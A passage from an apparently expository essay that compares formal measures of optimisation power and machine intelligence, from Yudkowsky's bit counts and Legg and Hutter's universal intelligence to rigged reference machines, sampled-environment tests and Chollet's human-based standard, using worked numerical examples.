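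Adding worse possible outcomes also raises the score. A program whose goal is to print the smallest whole number it can will print 0. If the printer has space for 10 digits, the program scores 33 bits. With space for 20, it scores 66, though the decision is just as easy. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the score seems to depend on the size of the problem space more than on anything else.

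That complaint is fair about the size of the score but not about the order of scores on one problem. However the tester weights the outcomes, a better outcome never scores lower than a worse one, because every outcome at least as good as the better one is also at least as good as the worse one. So two systems working on the same problem with the same goal keep their order, though a coarse count may produce a tie. The order of bit scores from different problems, such as chess and car design, can change with the weighting.

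### Allowing for luck

A random setting of the ten switches has one chance in 1,024 of being the fourth best, and would then also score 8 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) allows for luck by averaging the bits over all the outcomes an action might lead to. A random setting then averages about 1.4 bits, and only a system certain to get the worst outcome averages 0.

Averaging scores can also reverse a ranking that seems obvious. Suppose the possible outcomes are winning £0, £60, £90 or £100, each equally likely by default. A cautious system always gets £90, which scores 1 bit because half the outcomes are at least that good. A gambler gets £100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The £100 scores 2 bits and the £0 scores none, so the gambler averages 1.2 bits and scores higher than the cautious system, even though it wins an average of £60 rather than £90.

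The ranking places £90 above £60 but doesn't measure how much better it is. Yudkowsky saw that uncertain outcomes require a utility function as well as a ranking, and suggested instead counting the possible plans with at least as high an expected utility as the one the system chose. The cautious system does better on this version. But the tester now has to decide which plans are possible and estimate their consequences. If the system understands the situation better than the tester, its plans will look worse than they are. Yudkowsky says the main sign of this would be that the system keeps doing better than the tester expects.

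*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries another repair, replacing the share of outcomes with a share of utility. The tester measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst possible outcome, then finds what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For the £90 outcome that share is 190/250, which gives 0.4 bits. As the post points out, the score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. According to the post, adding an impossible disaster can push the score as low as we like. When I add an impossible loss of £1 million to the example, the score instead rises to 1 bit, the same as on the original measure, but the objection holds because an impossible outcome has still changed the score.

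Some pairs of systems can still be ranked when luck affects their outcomes. If one system is at least as likely as another to reach each level of the outcome ranking, it averages at least as many bits under any weighting of outcomes. The gambler and the cautious system can't be ranked this way, because the gambler is more likely to get £100 and the cautious system is more likely to get at least £90.

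### What would have happened anyway

Counting every outcome equally assumes that all outcomes would have been equally likely without the system. *Measuring Optimization Power* also allows a more realistic approach, which weights each outcome by the probability it would have had if nothing had been optimising. If the four best switch settings would have come up half the time anyway, reaching the fourth best scores 1 bit instead of 8.

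The meaning of "without the system" is often unclear. Suppose someone drives across a busy city, and the goal is to have an undamaged car at the end of an hour. If the car would otherwise have stayed in the garage, it would almost certainly have been undamaged anyway, so the driver scores close to 0. If random signals would otherwise have worked the pedals and steering wheel, and one such car in 1,000 would have survived, the driver scores about 10 bits. The random-signal baseline has the advantage that the signals act through the same body or machine as the system does. This removes some of the credit for mere strength. For example, a king gets less credit for moving armies, because random orders from him would move them too.

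A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If all possible worlds count equally, pressing the first button shows vastly more optimisation power, though both are equally easy to press. Using random presses as the baseline mostly removes this difference, because the best world then comes up half the time. But the commenter thinks finding the right baseline is the entire problem. To say how likely a taco is to turn up in a desert, a tester must already know what makes some outcomes harder to bring about than others, which is what the score was supposed to measure.

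Another commenter objects that the more we know about how a system works, the less its successes surprise us, so a chess program would stop counting as an optimiser once we understood it. The reply is that we should measure how surprised we would be if we believed no optimiser was present. This answers the objection but makes the score depend partly on the observer's beliefs. A high score also isn't automatically evidence of an optimiser. If any optimiser in the area would have scored at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits suggests that there isn't one, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

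People also use themselves as the baseline. Yudkowsky suggests that we give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to us, even if a chimpanzee could never find them. He thinks this is one reason people say AI has made no progress. A program that does much better than chance but still falls short of common sense scores many bits against a random baseline, but looks stupid to people who compare it with themselves.

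### Good results, hard problems and resources

*How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012) points out that a solution can be very hard to find without being very good. An AI whose solution is 10,000 bits harder to find than ours, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. Commenters replied that the small gain is due to the problem. If half of all solutions are already 99% as good as the best one, another 100 bits can't achieve much, whoever supplies them. I think the commenters are right about what the bits measure, but predicting how much a system will affect the world also requires knowing the value of the outcome.

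A small target can also be easy to hit. One commenter compares subtraction with the computer science problem of finding true-or-false values that make a complicated logical formula true. The tester can choose problems of both kinds so that a random guess has the same chance of being right, say one in 2¹⁰⁰. A pocket calculator and a program that could quickly solve any such formula would then both score 100 bits, though nobody knows how to write such a program.

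The formula also leaves out the resources a system uses. Another commenter notes that if these don't matter, the best method is usually an exhaustive search. Armstrong answers that real systems have deadlines. If someone is going to smash an AI unless it produces something within a year, and it spends the year searching, it achieves nothing and so scores nothing. But then the same program gets a different score with ten minutes than with ten years. Armstrong accepts this and attaches the score to the whole system, including its hardware and available power, instead of to the algorithm.

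Yudkowsky had already proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. By this measure, evolution is stupid compared with humans because it used billions of years and a planet full of organisms, even though it made butterflies, which no engineer can build. The tester still has to choose which resources count. Human engineers look efficient partly because people don't usually count the resources that evolution used to produce their brains. Similarly, Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue's programmers only had to build the chess computer once, while the machine had to optimise every game separately.

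Simple division has a worse problem, because bits grow slowly with the number of tries. Here is what happens when the searchers draw from a very large space and keep their best result.

| Searcher | Tries | Average bits | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random guess | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Random guesses | 1,000 | 10.8 | 0.01 |
| Skilled search | 20 | 10.8 | 0.54 |

The skilled searcher scores higher than the persistent guesser, as it should, but a searcher that guesses once and gives up scores highest. A tester can avoid this by requiring every searcher to reach the same result and comparing how many tries each one takes. The skilled searcher then needs a fiftieth as many tries as the persistent guesser, and giving up no longer helps.

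In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He doesn't equate it with bits, even after dividing them by resources, and he stresses in the comments that bits in one arbitrary domain aren't enough. Deep Blue may score highly at chess, but it can do only one thing, like the weather vane, so the tester still needs other goals and a way to weight them. The terms have also changed since 2008. Dovetail, a group that studies optimisation, now uses "optimization power" for optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, so 8 bits in four seconds would be a power of 2 bits per second.

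### Search efficiency in an amoeba and a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin compare the costs of reaching the same result in living things. Their paper, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in November 2025, addresses a dispute about whether organisms without brains can have cognition. They call the score described earlier *search efficiency*, or K. It is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the cost of blind search to the organism's cost.

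K is closely related to optimisation power. A blind searcher that tries switch settings at random needs 256 tries on average to hit one of the best four. A system that hits one on the first try has a K of 2.4 in base 10, which equals 8 bits. If it needs 16 tries, K falls to 1.2, or 4 bits. K is the logarithm of the blind searcher's tries divided by the system's, so the system's own search effort is subtracted from its score.

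Before computing K, a researcher must define a *problem space* with five parts: the states the organism could be in, the moves between them and their costs, the constraints that rule out some moves, an evaluation of how good each state is, and a horizon, which is how many steps ahead the organism can look. The blind searcher must face the same moves, costs and constraints as the organism. The horizon isn't in the formula, so it affects K only if it changes how the organism behaves.

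Chis-Ciure and Levin's simpler case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food ten cell lengths away, about 100 micrometres. They estimate that a cell moving at random would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to reach the food, while a real one takes about 100 seconds. The real cell is therefore 150 to 200 times as efficient as random search, which gives a K of 2.18 to 2.30. Another standard formula for random movement halves the estimated time for random search, which lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00.

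Chis-Ciure and Levin see the small size of that change as a sign that the measure is robust. But both formulas give the time it takes to wander a certain distance. A wandering cell would take much longer to reach one particular patch of food in a large dish. That time would increase with the size of the dish, so K would partly measure the dish's size.

The same formula can also score a weather vane. Suppose a vane points 179 degrees away from the wind and turns straight into it, one degree at a time, taking 179 steps. A pointer that moved one degree left or right at random would need 32,399 steps on average, so the vane's K is 2.26, in the middle of the amoeba's range. Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that the evaluation has to come from the system's own goals, and that a vane has none. They also define intelligence as reaching a goal despite unforeseen obstacles, which an amoeba can often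 do and a vane can't. Those are good reasons to treat the two differently, but neither is part of the formula. A researcher could account for the second by adding obstacles and recalculating K.

The other case is a flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*, that can regrow its head. In an experiment Levin's group published in 2019, a solution of barium chloride destroyed the heads of about 83% of the worms within three days. The worms stayed in the solution, and by day 37 they had grown new heads that tolerated it. The new heads used about 2,700 of 138,026 genetic sequences differently.

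To estimate how long blind search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change to just ten of those 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years to try them all. The worm took 37 days, which gives a K of about 21. They call this a minimum, since their assumptions favor blind search in many ways.

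But nobody measured the number ten. When I repeat the calculation with other numbers and leave everything else alone, K changes enormously.

| Genes that must change | K |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2,700 | 0.1 |
| 3 of 2,700 | 3.0 |
| 5 of 2,700 | 8.6 |
| 10 of 2,700 | 21 |
| 10 of 138,026 | 38 |

The calculation also assumes that nine correct changes are no better than none. Suppose a safe has two dials with 100 positions each. If both dials must be right before anything happens, a thief may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it is right, 200 tries are enough. The worm's search would speed up in the same way if each correct change made a cell slightly more tolerant and the searcher kept any change that helped. With 100,000 cells, one round is enough to test all 2,700 genes, so finding ten would take ten rounds, or twelve and a half days. That is faster than the real worm,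 and K becomes −0.5. This searcher keeps what works, so it isn't completely blind, but it needs no understanding of barium or of heads.

Chis-Ciure and Levin also claim that K adds up across the stages of a search, provided that the cost ratios of the stages multiply. This condition is easy to overlook, and only the silent safe meets it. There, someone who knows the code has a K of 2 for each dial and 4 for both together. With the clicking safe, the thief needs up to 200 tries and the person who knows the code needs two, so K is 2 for each dial and still 2 for both together.

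Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K depends heavily on the choice of problem space. For a small brain circuit, they say, the blind search could be over connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of spikes, and each choice would change K. They see it as a strength that the measure forces researchers to state such choices. I agree, but stating them doesn't make an amoeba's K of 2 comparable with a flatworm's 21, because the gap comes mostly from the guess about ten genes.

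Comparisons within one problem space are much more reliable. If a second strain of flatworm took 74 days to grow tolerant heads, its K would be 0.3 lower than the first strain's in every row of the table, because the time for blind search is the same for both and cancels out. The researcher could leave out the blind searcher and compare 37 days with 74. But the ranking can also depend on whether K is calculated from time or energy. Chis-Ciure and Levin want K to reflect physical work, such as energy used, but both of their worked cases use time. If the slower strain used half as much total energy as the first, it would rank second on time but first on energy.

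## Averaging over all goals and environments

A researcher can rank two strains of flatworm because both face the same problem, but people who call one system more intelligent than another usually have many problems in mind. A score for ordinary chess cannot show how well a player would cope with different rules. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if the rules had changed, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its programmers adapted it.

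No single environment can show that an agent is intelligent, at least if the environment contains no randomness. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves this by recording an agent's actions in one run and building a second agent that repeats them and ignores everything it observes. Both agents earn the same reward. For example, a recording of a grandmaster's winning moves will beat the same chess program again if the program always replies in the same way, but against a different opponent it will soon attempt an illegal move.

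The more environments a test includes, the harder it is to pass with a recording. Legg and Hutter's measure, *universal intelligence*, includes every environment that a computer could simulate and adds up an agent's success across them.

### The formula term by term

The universal intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ in a set called E.

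V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in one environment. This total could be infinite, since the loop between agent and environment can run forever. The usual solution is to *discount* later rewards. If each round of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten rounds away counts as about 0.42, and an agent gains little from planning more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this solution because some tasks require planning further ahead than any fixed discount allows. Instead, they admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. For example, an environment might offer up to 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Later rewards are still discounted, but the discount now depends on the environment, so the weighting of environments also determines how much an agent gains from patience.

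E contains all the *computable* environments that meet this condition, those for which some program can calculate the probability of each next perception. This excludes environments that have no finite description, most of which would have no pattern to learn. Computable environments can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can give the probability of heads as one half, even though no program can list the results of real coin tosses in advance.

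E contains infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give each one a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The program runs on a *reference machine*, a universal computer with its own programming language. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts as much as 1,024 environments with 20-bit programs.

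The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" earns the note. After 12 rounds, any sensible player would keep saying "yes", but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says it in round 13. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. A good metric should reward the choice that the evidence supports, even though that choice sometimes ends badly. Weighting by simplicity does this on average, because "yes earns the note" takes a shorter program than the same rule with an exception in round 13.

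The weight depends on an environment's complexity, not on how hard it is to do well there. A complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is easy. It adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The formula has no symbol for a goal because each environment's rewards define one. An environment that rewards winning at chess and one that rewards losing are separate members of E, so the measure covers many goals without listing any. The programs for these two environments differ by only a few instructions, so on most machines they should get similar weights. Like any test that relies on rewards, the measure would underrate a paperclip maximiser that didn't want them.

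### Which agents score well

Legg and Hutter compare simple agents to show that the measure gives sensible results. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. A basic learner does better by keeping a table of the reward that followed each action after each observation, and usually repeating the action that worked best. This learner fails in a game that rewards pressing a different button from last time, because its table doesn't include its previous action. A learner that remembers the last two rounds can win that game.

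But the learner with the longer memory does badly on a playground slide, because it considers only the next reward. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each round, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down in the next round. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting. The learner still stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb, while an agent that looks two rewards ahead learns to climb. Each improvement helps the agent succeed in more environments, which raises its score.

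Deep Blue scores below even the basic learner. Its success at chess adds very little, since chess takes a fairly long program to describe, and it gets almost nothing from the many simpler games that the basic learner can pick up. One of the measure's attractions is that this low score quantifies the complaint that Deep Blue can do only one thing.

*AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating the measure's weights as the probabilities of the environments. After each perception, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the perception well and lowers that of the others. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Suppose there are only two environments. The first has probability 2/3 and rewards pressing the left button, and the second has probability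 1/3 and rewards pressing the right button. AIXI presses left. If it gets no reward, it rules out the first environment and presses right from then on.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case, so no computer can run AIXI or calculate an exact universal intelligence score. Legg and Hutter compare their definition of intelligence to defining a random sequence as one without any pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but redefining "random" as "passes our tests" would be worse, because someone could then design a patterned sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter think it possible that people would score no higher than some learning algorithms, because human brains specialize in information from human senses.

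### How the weights decide the ranking

Legg and Hutter say that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". They argue that all known general models of computation can compute the same things, so computation isn't specific to one culture or species the way an IQ test is. But they concede that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

For example, agent A might score 0.9 on the first task and 0.2 on the second, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.6.

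| Weight of first task | Weight of second task | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4/9 | 5/9 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The formula gives the first task twice the weight of the second if the first task's program is one bit shorter. If a different reference machine makes the second task's program one bit shorter instead, the weights swap and B now scores higher than A, even though neither agent has changed.

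Defenders of the measure can appeal to the *invariance theorem* for Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal computer can run programs written for another if it first loads an interpreter, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on what the program describes. This makes little difference to an object whose shortest program is a million bits long, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If the interpreter in each direction is ten bits long, changing the machine can multiply one environment's weight by about 1,000 and divide another's by about 1,000, so their relative importance can change by a factor of about a million.

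### Rigged reference machines

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly the choice of reference machine can affect the scores. It keeps the basic formula and changes only the reference machine, with rewards discounted so that every score lies between 0 and 1. The method works because a set of weights can be very lopsided and still count as universal, provided that every computable environment has some weight.

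In the simplest example, one environment gets a weight of 0.999, and all the usual environments share the remaining 0.001. In the heavily weighted environment, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where it gets the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets nothing forever. An agent therefore scores above 0.999 if its first action leads to heaven and below 0.001 if it leads to hell, whatever it does afterwards.

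Leike and Hutter use the same heaven-or-hell environment to give AIXI a low score. They take the AIXI that is best under some ordinary machine and build the environment so that its first action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that takes a different first action and then does nothing useful scores at least 0.999. They can also lower AIXI's score without changing the measure, by building AIXI for a badly chosen machine. Its score can then be as close as they like to the lowest that any agent could get.

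One can also rig the measure to favour almost any policy, including doing nothing. Suppose doing nothing earns 0.3 on average under ordinary weights.

1. Build an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture of environments for as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets no more reward.
2. Give this environment 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture 1%.
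3. An agent that does nothing still earns 0.3, because both parts treat it the same way.
4. An agent that acts in the first round earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so it scores at most 0.01.

Doing nothing is now the best way to start. An agent gains by acting only once the rewards it can expect from doing nothing have fallen below about 0.01. Leike and Hutter can make the ordinary mixture's share small enough to delay that point until the remaining rewards hardly count. The same construction works for any policy that a computer can carry out. "Close to the top" means close to the best possible score under this machine, which is only about 0.3. The policy gets there without becoming good at anything, because the machine makes every alternative worse.

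AIXI may not be able to recover from bad starting weights by learning. A system that only predicts a sequence can recover, because it sees the right answer each time, whatever it guessed. But an agent sees the results only of the actions it takes. If AIXI starts out nearly certain that anything except doing nothing leads to hell, it will do nothing, and so never get the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter describe a machine under which AIXI would go on predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly, when tossing a coin would get half of them right.

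Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, shows that the choice of reference machine can reduce the universal measure to a test on a single environment. For any environment, there is a reference machine that gives it half the weight and all the others together almost none. Every agent's universal score is then practically half its score in that environment. If the environment is chess, Deep Blue ranks near the top.

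### Why no agent is best everywhere

A tester might try to avoid using weights by ranking one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. An agent is *Pareto optimal*, a term from economics, if no other agent beats it in this way. On our two tasks, an agent C that scores 0.3 and 0.1 isn't Pareto optimal, because A and B each score higher on both.

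One policy Pareto dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates another once the test includes all computable environments. If policy A dominated policy B, there would be a first point at which they acted differently after the same history. Some environment produces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that takes B's next action and nothing to any other agent. B does better than A there, so A can't dominate B. This environment is computable because its program needs only a finite history and one action. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including one that presses the same button forever.

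Each improved learner on the playground slide does better than the last in most environments that anyone would think of, but there are always some in which the simpler agent's mistakes lead to more reward. So to claim that one agent is more intelligent than another, one has to either consider fewer environments or decide how much the unusual ones matter.

Giving every environment the same weight doesn't work either. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which covers methods that search a finite set of options without trying any twice. If all possible problems count equally, every such method does equally well on average. Suppose each of three boxes contains either £1 or nothing, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. A searcher that opens two boxes has a 3/4 chance of finding some money, whichever two it opens and however it uses the contents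 of the first to choose the second. If money turns up more often in the last box, a searcher that starts there does better.

The AI researcher Bruce Edmonds argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply, because they don't weight environments equally. That is correct, but since all the searchers tie under equal weights, any difference between their average scores must come from treating some problems as more important than others.

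Leike and Hutter found that a reference machine can produce a similar tie. Suppose only the first 100 rounds count and the agent has two buttons. Every program on this machine begins with 100 bits, which determine, round by round, whether the buttons work normally or swap functions. Since all the patterns of swapping are equally likely, pressing left has the same expected result as pressing right in every round. All agents therefore get the same score, which is also the highest possible. This machine is peculiar, since it has no program of 100 bits or fewer, and a longer test requires a new machine.

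### The search for a natural machine

Most people would say that these machines are contrived and that a universal test should use a natural one, but it's harder to say which machines are natural. Lisp and Prolog are both respectable programming languages, yet they give short programs to different environments. Lisp is built around lists, so its short programs describe environments with list-like structures, while Prolog is built around logical rules and has short programs for environments that follow such rules.

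Legg and Hutter suggest choosing a very simple machine, such as one with few internal states and symbols. This would exclude the worst cases, but a machine can often use fewer states if it has more symbols, so the tester still has to decide how to weigh one against the other. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid the choice by rating machines on how easily they simulate one another. In his scheme, each universal machine simulates others at random, more often picking those for which it needs only a short interpreter. If the share of time spent on each machine became stable, it would show how natural that machine was. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because the process has no stable set of shares.

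Another idea is to accept only machines that can run a standard machine's programs using a short interpreter, and vice versa. This still requires choosing the standard machine, and it excludes less than one might hope. For the machine that favours a chosen policy, Leike and Hutter calculate that an interpreter for the standard machine takes only about ten bits if an agent is to abandon that policy when its expected reward falls below a thousandth. In the other direction, the interpreter mainly has to describe the standard machine and the favoured policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. Intelligence measures based on two machines with short interpreters for each other can therefore differ completely on which agents are intelligent.

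A more useful requirement is symmetry, which means that every environment has the same weight as its mirror image, in which good and bad rewards are swapped. The action that leads to hell in one version of the heaven-or-hell environment then leads to heaven in the other. Every agent gets about half marks from the pair, so AIXI no longer fails, and the ranking depends on the other environments. But symmetry doesn't prevent Hibbard's kind of rigging. A machine could still give nearly all the weight to chess and its mirror image, and an agent that could play both would come first even if it could do nothing else.

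### Tests that someone can run

Testers have to replace Kolmogorov complexity with something they can calculate. An early attempt was the C-test, published in 1998 by Hernández-Orallo and a colleague, which asks people or programs to continue sequences of letters. It measures a sequence's complexity by the running time as well as the length of a program that generates it, which makes the measure computable. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12.

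Each question in the C-test has one explanation that is much simpler than any other. According to Legg and Hutter, this makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine. If the right answer's program is 20 bits shorter than any rival's, a change of machine that alters lengths by a few bits can't make another answer the simplest. But a letter sequence doesn't respond to anything the agent does, so the test can't show whether an agent explores well.

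*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces an interactive test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. The test samples environment programs at random, because working out the complexity of each environment would have been far too slow. The C-test had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. Longer programs automatically come up less often in the random sample, so the tester can average an agent's rewards without weighting them by complexity.

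They wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with eight commands, and added a ninth that produces a random symbol. In each round, the program read the agent's latest actions, then produced an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a round. They ran each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so an agent that acts at random should score zero.

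Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs in each test. With 100,000 rounds per program, the ranking from lowest to highest was as follows.

| Agent | How it learns |
|---|---|
| Random | It doesn't |
| Freq | Tracks the average reward for each action and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Estimates the value of each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives credit to earlier actions |
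| HLQ(λ) | Does the same as Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by modelling the environment and simulating possible futures |

Legg and Veness expected this order, but it depends partly on how long the test lasts. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI fell in the ranking while the others kept their order, apparently because its complicated model takes longer to learn. So the ranking of two agents can reverse even when the reference machine stays the same.

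Legg and Veness got much the same results when they varied the machine's number of symbols from 2 to 20, swapped the order of rewards and observations, and allowed programs more computing time. They accept that these changes are minor and that BF is only one data point, though they find it encouraging that it was the first machine they tried. This is also a fairly easy case. Several of the agents are extensions of the one before, so almost any reasonable collection of environments would probably put them in a similar order. Comparing an agent that is good at language with one that is good at navigation would be a harder test.

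It's also difficult to judge whether the sampled environments are worth doing well in. Nearly 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five symbols weren't very interesting, and they couldn't understand many of those with about 30. They suggest that a more complex reference machine could resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that each kind of problem came up about as often as it does in life. Such a test would be more useful, but someone would have to decide how common each kind of problem is in life, and the answer is different for a bat than for a human.

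### People against a simple algorithm

Legg and Veness describe a test based on similar ideas that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave to people and a simple learning algorithm in 2011. The algorithm was Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each state. The environments had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and rewards and punishments moved around these states along a fixed random path. The testers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a common computer program.

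The people did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect this is because the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. They also think the test differs greatly from universal intelligence, because its small networks of states leave out most of the environments a program can produce.

Even so, Legg and Hutter had allowed for this sort of result. Someone fully committed to a universal measure could accept that people aren't much more intelligent than a table of numbers. Most people would instead conclude that the test left out what people are good at. But they can't also claim that the best test favours no species, unless they have another reason to give the missing problems more weight. One possible reason is that people care more about problems like their own, which leads some researchers to restrict the test to human tasks.

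### Choosing the weights openly

In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) proposes a version of the measure that makes these choices explicit instead of leaving them implicit in a programming language. The tester lists the environments, the goals that matter in each, and the time allowed to achieve them. One probability distribution weights the environments, and another weights the goals within each. The agent receives the goal as a separate input, and its weighted average success is its *pragmatic general intelligence*.

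Suppose a tester gives a kitchen a weight of 0.6 and a garden 0.4. In the kitchen, cooking and cleaning matter equally, and in the garden the only goal is weeding. A robot scores 0.8 for cooking, 0.4 for cleaning and 0.1 for weeding. It averages 0.6 in the kitchen, so its overall score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.40. Someone who mostly wants a gardener can give the garden more weight, which lowers the robot's score.

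This version still depends on human judgement, but it makes disagreements easier to handle because people may not need to agree on exact weights. In the example with two tasks, A beats B whenever the first task has more than 4/9 of the weight. So people who agree that the first task matters at least as much as the second can also agree that A should rank first, even if one wants equal weights and another wants 90% on the first task. A tester could publish the range of weights for which a ranking holds, which would be more informative than one score.

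Goertzel also defines an efficient version, which divides success by the computing resources used. As with dividing bits by tries, an agent that achieves very little can get the highest score if it uses few enough resources. Legg and Hutter object to including efficiency at all. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. A tester can avoid both problems by reporting success and resources separately.

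*Intellectual breadth*, another of Goertzel's measures, describes how evenly an agent's success is spread across tasks. With four equally weighted tasks and the same resources for each, an agent that does equally well on all four has a breadth of 2 bits, and one that succeeds only on one, as Deep Blue would on chess, has a breadth of 0. Breadth doesn't depend on the level of success, so a generalist that scores 0.01 on every task is as broad as one that scores 0.99.

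### Weighting goals by how much the system must change

A tester could also give more weight to goals that the system could pursue after a small modification. This would be fairer to the paperclip maximiser, which might need only a small edit to maximise staples instead. But if each extra bit of modification halves the weight, the system's existing goal dominates the score. A weather vane needs no modification to point into the wind. If turning the pointer round to point downwind is a ten-bit change, that goal gets about a thousandth of the weight, and chess gets practically none. The vane would score almost 1, as would any other system that did its own job well.

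A better method would be to keep the same goals and weights for every system and record how well each one does after a modification of limited size. With a ten-bit limit, the vane could do two things, while a language model could do far more because a few words of instruction can change its task. The limit matters because a large enough modification could contain the solution. If an engineer added a chess computer to the vane, for example, the engineer would deserve the credit for its moves.

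The tester must still decide how to measure the size of a modification. A sentence typed into a language model is a tiny change if measured in characters. A few minutes of further training could change millions of the model's parameters, though it may use only a few examples. The results will depend on whether the tester counts characters, changed parameters or training examples, just as they depend on the choice of reference machine.

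### Letting the environments vote

Even with agreed weights, an average requires rewards from different environments to be comparable. Doubling all the rewards in one environment has the same effect as doubling its weight. Alexander avoids this problem by treating the environments as voters in an election between two agents. Each environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward there, and a lead of 10,000 counts no more than a lead of 0.00001.

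Ranking agents by a simple majority vote across environments can produce a cycle. Suppose three agents rank A, B, C in the first environment, B, C, A in the second and C, A, B in the third. A ranks above B in two of the three environments, B ranks above C in two, and C ranks above A in two, so there is no overall ranking. With infinitely many environments, it isn't clear what a majority would be.

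Alexander replaces the majority with an *ultrafilter*, a rule that specifies which groups of environments are enough to decide a comparison between two agents. However the environments are divided into two groups, exactly one group is decisive. A decisive group stays decisive when environments are added to it, and the environments that two decisive groups share also form a decisive group. The last condition prevents circular rankings. If A does better than B throughout one decisive group, and B does better than C throughout another, then A does better than C in every environment the two groups share, which is enough to rank A above C.

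The drawback is that the ranking depends on the choice of ultrafilter. Suppose the environments are numbered, and A does better in all the even ones and B in all the odd ones. Either the even or the odd environments form a winning group, so one agent wins, and the other's infinitely many victories don't affect the result. A team that behaves like A in the even environments and like B in the odd ones does at least as well as either agent in every environment, yet it ranks equal to the winner. Alexander describes the ultrafilter as a convenient way to package several complicated choices, such as how much risk an agent should take.

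The method is also purely theoretical. Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters exist in which no single environment decides every comparison, but nobody can write one down. With a finite list of environments, such as the 10,000 programs in a sampled test, any ultrafilter would let one environment decide every comparison.

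## Using human abilities as the standard

A tester who can't find neutral weights can instead choose the problems that people care about and say so. François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, takes this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He thinks tests of machine intelligence should use human tasks and assume only the knowledge that people are born with.

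He also thinks most AI tests measure the wrong thing, skill, which developers can increase as much as they like with built-in knowledge or practice data. For example, a program could store millions of game situations with a good move for each, and handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar one. With enough data it could play almost any video game well, but it would fail if the rules changed. OpenAI trained its program Five on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to win.

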